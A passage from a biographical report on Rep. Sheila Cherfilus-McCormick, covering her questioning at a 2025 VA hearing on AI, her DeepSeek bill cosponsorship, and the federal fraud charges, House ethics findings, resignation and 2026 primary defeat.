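Cherfilus-McCormick was the only member at the second hearing, on September 15, 2025, who had also attended the first. By then, more than 85,000 VA employees were using VA GPT, a tool for drafting emails and summarizing documents, and the department was about to test software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient. Carol Harris of the GAO testified that 72% of the health service's AI use cases were "high-impact", meaning they could affect people's rights or safety.

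Cherfilus-McCormick returned to the two subjects she had pressed in 2024. She said the VA had been trying for years to standardize its medical records without success, and asked Worthington how confident he was that it could standardize AI. She also asked whether the department should step back and get this right first. Worthington said he was confident because the VA was running trials before choosing tools for the whole department. That approach would prevent hospitals from each buying their own version of the same product, but it did not address the inconsistent records that a shared tool would have to read.

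Worthington's answer on bias was more concrete than in 2024. White House rules now required the VA to test high-impact AI across demographic groups before using it, and to keep monitoring it afterward. She asked how the VA was doing this. He replied that the people responsible for each use case had committed to meeting the rules, but he gave no test results.

She raised the same concern with Harris, who spoke mainly about privacy and said that the VA needed more privacy officers. She also asked Mohammad Ghassemi, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, for an example of someone who had removed bias well. He told her that removing bias was possible but that each data set needed its own approach, and he pointed to a field of research rather than a working system.

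Nikki Budzinski, who had succeeded her as ranking member, was more skeptical. She said a hearing on AI felt "like a distraction" while the VA was struggling with basic technology, and she was not convinced the VA was ready to use AI. She also followed up on two of Cherfilus-McCormick's questions from 2024. She quoted Worthington's earlier answer on bias to him and asked whether the Trump administration's limits on data collection would make the VA's AI less effective. He said it would depend on the case.

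The other follow-up was about the claims software. Budzinski said the VA's inspector general had found it ineffective at helping staff set the correct start date for benefits under the PACT Act, a law on veterans' exposure to toxic substances. Cherfilus-McCormick had asked in 2024 how the VA measured such failures, and a proper answer then might have revealed the problem sooner.

### Bills and other public statements

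She was an original cosponsor of one AI bill, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 1121*, 2025). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, led the bill. It would have barred federal employees from using the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on government devices, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. The two sponsors said the Chinese government could use the app for surveillance and misinformation. No known statement from Cherfilus-McCormick gives her own reasons, though the bill fit her concern about who could access government data.

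Cherfilus-McCormick is not known to have been the main sponsor of any AI bill. She introduced her own bill, an economic development plan for Haiti, on February 7, 2025, the same day the DeepSeek bill was introduced, according to LegiPlex's list of her legislation, *Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick 2025-2026 Regular Session*. She cosponsored many bills, so others may deal with AI.

She does not seem to have regularly discussed AI in her public communications either. In the week of the September 2025 hearing, her office's *Press Releases* included statements on two House votes and an announcement of a bipartisan VA oversight effort, but nothing on AI.

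She has no known statements on the risks of advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it or its use in a large-scale catastrophe. Her remarks on deepfakes were the closest she came to discussing AI's dangers outside the VA.

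## The charges, the ethics findings and her resignation

In 2021 Florida overpaid Trinity by more than $5 million for pandemic work. Federal prosecutors say Cherfilus-McCormick and her brother stole most of that money and used part of it to fund her first winning campaign. She has pleaded not guilty. Separately, a House panel found she had broken ethics rules on 25 counts, many of which had little to do with the overpayment.

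### Trinity's vaccination contract

The House Ethics Committee's *Statement of Alleged Violations* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the money. It draws on bank records, messages and 28 interviews, but because it is a charging document, it gives the investigators' side.

In early 2021 Florida's emergency management agency was hiring companies, without competitive bids, to register more people in minority communities for COVID-19 vaccines. On February 24 Cherfilus-McCormick sent the agency a two-page proposal from Essential Community Health, an organization she had incorporated three months earlier. The agency accepted it within three days. On March 4 it accepted a second letter from her, on Trinity's letterhead, offering the same work at generally higher rates. The agency treated the two as one company and paid Trinity. Essential Community Health's other co-founder testified that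 the contracts had nothing to do with that organization.

Days later, Trinity opened a bank account for the state's payments. That same week, Cherfilus-McCormick, her brother Edwin Cherfilus and her sister each registered a company. Under an undated, unsigned agreement, her company, SCM Consulting, would have received 60% of the project's revenue after wages and other obligations. Her brother's company, EC Firm, would have received 15% and her sister's 10%. The three companies were to provide staff, but investigators found no evidence that they did. Her brother testified that EC Firm had helped with billing, training and supervision.

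### The overpayment and the campaign

Her brother sent the state an invoice for $50,578.50 in May 2021, according to the Miami Herald's account of the indictment. The state paid $5,057,850, 100 times as much, and the money reached Trinity's account on July 1. Including errors on other invoices, the state overpaid by at least $5.78 million, about 40% of the $14.4 million Trinity received under the contract.

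The state made the original mistake, so the theft charges depend on what the siblings knew and did afterward. Roll Call's *Rep. Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick indictment details allegations* (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, Cherfilus-McCormick texted her brother a screenshot of the account showing the overpayment, and they did not return the money. Her brother told the House investigators that he hadn't known about the overpayment until the state contacted Trinity years later. These accounts conflict, so the screenshot could be one of the most important pieces of evidence at a trial.

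Prosecutors say the siblings moved the money through several accounts to disguise its source, then spent it on themselves and her campaign. The Miami Herald reported that the indictment describes $1.14 million going to benefit the campaign, as well as the purchase of a 3.14-carat yellow diamond ring.

The House investigators gave a much higher figure, saying that at least $3.6 million of Trinity's contract money had reached the campaign, if only briefly. They counted money from the whole contract, whereas the theft charges concern the $5 million overpayment. This difference matters for her largest loan, which can't have come from the overpayment because Trinity wired her $2 million on June 23, 2021, and she lent it to the campaign the next day, a week before the overpayment arrived.

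Most of the loan did not pay for campaigning. The campaign returned $1.98 million to her on July 2, just after a reporting period ended. She had texted an adviser that she was "not planning on using that amount just leveraging", and agreed when he said that nobody had to know. The texts are strong evidence that she meant the loan to make the campaign look richer than it was.

Candidates can lend their campaigns unlimited amounts of their own money, but corporations cannot contribute to campaigns. Whether her loans were legal therefore depends partly on whether the money from Trinity was hers. Her salary there was about $86,000 a year. She has said publicly that the far larger payments in 2021 were years of profit-sharing the company owed her.

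Neither she nor Trinity gave investigators an agreement showing this. A Trinity spreadsheet listed SCM Consulting at $40 an hour. At that rate, the company would have had to work around the clock for more than 17 years to earn the nearly $6.4 million that Trinity recorded paying it. Her brother said the payment was instead based on a percentage of profits. A family business might well have made such an arrangement informally, so the missing paperwork doesn't disprove her explanation. But her explanation doesn't account well for the overpaid money, because that money wasn't Trinity's profit.

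### The civil suit and the criminal case

The payment led to a civil suit and a criminal case and was also part of the House inquiry. The three proceedings had different standards of proof.

| Proceeding | Against | Standard of proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's civil suit | Trinity | More likely than not | Settled on April 9, 2025 |
| Federal criminal case | Cherfilus-McCormick and three others | Beyond a reasonable doubt | She pleaded not guilty; no verdict known as of December 5, 2026 |
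| House ethics inquiry | Cherfilus-McCormick | Clear and convincing evidence | Panel found 25 of 27 counts proved; she resigned before any penalty |

Florida sued Trinity on December 30, 2024, for "conversion", the wrongful taking or keeping of another's property. The state alleged in its complaint that Trinity had received money it "was not entitled to and had not earned", according to *How a Florida Congresswoman and Her Family Allegedly Siphoned Millions From Taxpayers*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon.

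Trinity settled through mediation, agreeing to repay $5.62 million over 15 years, about 97% of what the state wanted. The settlement is good evidence that the company owed the money, but it did not establish whether anyone had acted dishonestly. Her brother testified that the siblings' companies did not have to contribute, and that no one had discussed her contributing personally.

A federal grand jury in Miami indicted Cherfilus-McCormick on November 19, 2025, on 15 counts (case 25-cr-20500). Her co-defendants are her brother, her aide Nadege LeBlanc and her tax preparer, David Spencer. If convicted, she faces up to 53 years in prison, her brother 35, Spencer 33 and LeBlanc 10, according to the Justice Department's *South Florida Congresswoman Charged with Stealing $5 Million in FEMA Funds*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) funded the vaccination contract. The department adds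 that an indictment is only an allegation and that all four are presumed innocent.

Beyond the overpayment, prosecutors accuse Cherfilus-McCormick and LeBlanc of using straw donors, people who give someone else's money in their own names, to get around the limit on contributions. The House investigators quoted a June 2021 text in which Cherfilus-McCormick told her treasurer that her sister "had to give money to Nadege for her to make another donation". LeBlanc has pleaded not guilty.

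Prosecutors also say that Cherfilus-McCormick and Spencer reduced her 2021 taxes by claiming political and personal spending as business expenses and inflating her gifts to charity. The House investigators found that she had deducted $1.2 million in donations that did not appear in her bank records.

Her lawyer entered the not-guilty plea on February 3, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rep. Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick Pleads Not Guilty in Fraud Case* (2026). Lyons's *Defense, feds jointly ask judge to move Cherfilus-McCormick criminal trial* dates the plea to early March, but Bloomberg Government's report is more likely to be right because it was published on the day of the plea.

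The trial was first scheduled for late January 2026, then for April 20. In mid-April, prosecutors and all four defendants asked Judge Darrin Gayles to postpone it to early February 2027. The defense had already received 1.2 million records to review, with more to come. It is unclear whether Gayles agreed. The charges were still pending in August, and no change of plea is known as of December 5, 2026.

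Cherfilus-McCormick says the investigations were politically motivated. In a July 2026 interview quoted in *After indictment and resignation, Cherfilus-McCormick asks voters to return her to Congress* (Man, 2026), she complained of "weaponization of the DOJ, not just from one party, from both sides". The timing makes a purely partisan motive less likely. The federal investigation began in 2024 under Joe Biden, a Democrat, although the indictment came under Donald Trump. The House inquiry began earlier, and Democrats made up half the committee responsible for it. This does not rule out her broader claim about both parties.

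### What the House counts covered

The House inquiry began with a referral from the Office of Congressional Ethics, an independent body that reviews allegations against House members. *OCE Referral Regarding Rep. Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick* (2023) raised questions about campaign money and an unpaid adviser, more than a year before Florida sued Trinity. The Ethics Committee announced its inquiry on December 27, 2023, and widened it in June 2024 after a second referral. Its investigators issued 59 subpoenas and, in December 2025, adopted 27 counts, which the committee made public in January 2026.

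Eighteen of the counts dealt with campaign money. Some covered the payments from Trinity, and others covered the groups that paid the campaign's bills. One of those groups was Leadership in Action, a state political committee that received about $232,000 from SCM Consulting in 2021. Cherfilus-McCormick's lawyer at the time didn't dispute that the committee might have spent the money supporting her. He said she had expected the committee to handle and report the payments correctly, and that the federal rules on working with allied groups were unclear.

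Another set of payments began with Petrogaz-Haiti, a Florida-registered company that received at least $12.5 million from Haiti's finance ministry in 2021. The next year, the company and its owner gave $810,000 to Progressive People, a group run by Cherfilus-McCormick's husband and a political ally, Michael Joseph. Progressive People passed $725,000 to Truth & Justice, whose director testified that it was basically "a fund created to facilitate" her campaign.

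Her husband testified that he didn't know Petrogaz-Haiti had funded his group or that any of the money supported her campaign. Her lawyer noted that the referral did not suggest she had known about Truth & Justice's payments to a campaign printer.

The campaign's public reports were also badly wrong. In April 2022 it reported $1,675,609 in cash, but its bank accounts held $27,301. The false figure made Cherfilus-McCormick look far better funded than a primary challenger who reported $208,236 and had more money than she did. Most of the error came from loans the campaign had counted more than once. It removed the duplicates in September, about three weeks after she won the primary.

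Five counts concerned her personal financial disclosures. She filed none for her 2018 or 2020 campaigns. Her disclosure for the special election was due on July 2, 2021, but she filed it on December 22, seven weeks after the primary. Democrats therefore chose her without seeing the disclosure that listed her payments from Trinity.

Three counts were about her work in office. During her first months in Congress, an unpaid campaign adviser helped produce official mailings and advertisements and drafted priorities for her committee work. House rules generally bar members from accepting free labor for official business. He also took a 20% commission on the House's payments to a printer, which raised its prices to cover his share. The House paid that printer $97,309. Her lawyer said that a new member and her "novice staff" had sought advice from someone they trusted, unaware that this could break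 the rules. Investigators answered that her orientation had covered the restriction and that committee staff had reminded her office of it.

The last of these three counts accused her of favoring friends and supporters when she requested federal money for local projects. She submitted three projects recommended by Joseph and the adviser, one of them against her staff's advice. She also took a special interest in a foundation's request for telemedicine tablets, which won $2.2 million. A business run by the foundation's head later sent text messages for her campaign, which has not paid for them. He testified that she had made him no promises about the request.

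The final count accused her of a lack of candor and diligence during the inquiry. She initially handed over more than 2,600 documents but withdrew from a voluntary interview the day before. She later invoked her Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate herself.

### A hearing before the trial

In January 2026 her lawyer, Michael Stroud, asked the committee to wait until the criminal case was over so that she could "fully participate", according to WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami. He also asked it to dismiss the matter, but the committee went ahead. The House Ethics Committee's *Notice of Motion* (2026) asked the panel to find that no important facts were in dispute and that the evidence proved every count.

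The hearing on March 26 was the committee's first public trial of a member in nearly 16 years, according to FlaglerLive, a Florida news site. Quesada reported in *Ethics Committee Finds Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick Guilty of 25 Ethics Charges* that William Barzee, who now represented her, called her "absolutely innocent" but "in between a rock and a hard place". Barzee said any decision by the panel could harm her right to a fair trial. Prosecutors might use her answers against her if she testified, but staying silent meant giving up her best chance to explain the payments.

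Mark DeSaulnier of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the hearing was "not a criminal trial" and was meant to determine whether she had broken House rules and ethical standards, Roll Call reported. This answers only part of Barzee's objection, because a public finding on the same payments could still influence jurors. But waiting could have prevented the committee from ruling at all, because a trial in February 2027 would have begun a month after her term ended, and the committee has no power over former members.

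The panel deliberated until well past midnight. One member said it had held "a good, robust discussion on all counts" and voted on each, according to The Pulse of NH's *Democrat Rep. Cherfilus-McCormick found guilty of 25 ethics violations* (2026).

The House ethics panel found 25 counts proved, including one that accused her of laundering Trinity's money. Although that count cited a criminal law, the finding concerned House rules and was not a criminal conviction. The panel rejected the count on candor and the one on laundering money from Petrogaz-Haiti, but upheld a separate count that she had accepted improper contributions from that company. The House Ethics Committee's *Statement of the Chairman and Ranking Member of the Committee on Ethics* (2026) announced the result without giving reasons.

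### Resignation and the 2026 primary

The full committee scheduled a hearing for 2 p.m. on April 21 to decide what penalty to recommend. The options ranged from a reprimand or fine to expulsion, which requires a two-thirds vote of the House. Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, had said he would force a vote to expel her, and several Democrats had suggested she leave. She had vowed to stay in Congress while she fought the charges.

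She resigned minutes before the hearing. The committee lost jurisdiction and never recommended a penalty, so the House did not vote on expelling her. Her resignation did not end the criminal case.

She remained a candidate for the redrawn 20th district and told voters she had done nothing wrong. In the Democratic primary on August 18, she finished fourth of five with 6,193 votes (9.2%). Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a sitting member of Congress, won with 45.3%. Dale Holness, who had lost to Cherfilus-McCormick by five votes in 2021, came second, more than 9,000 votes ahead of her.
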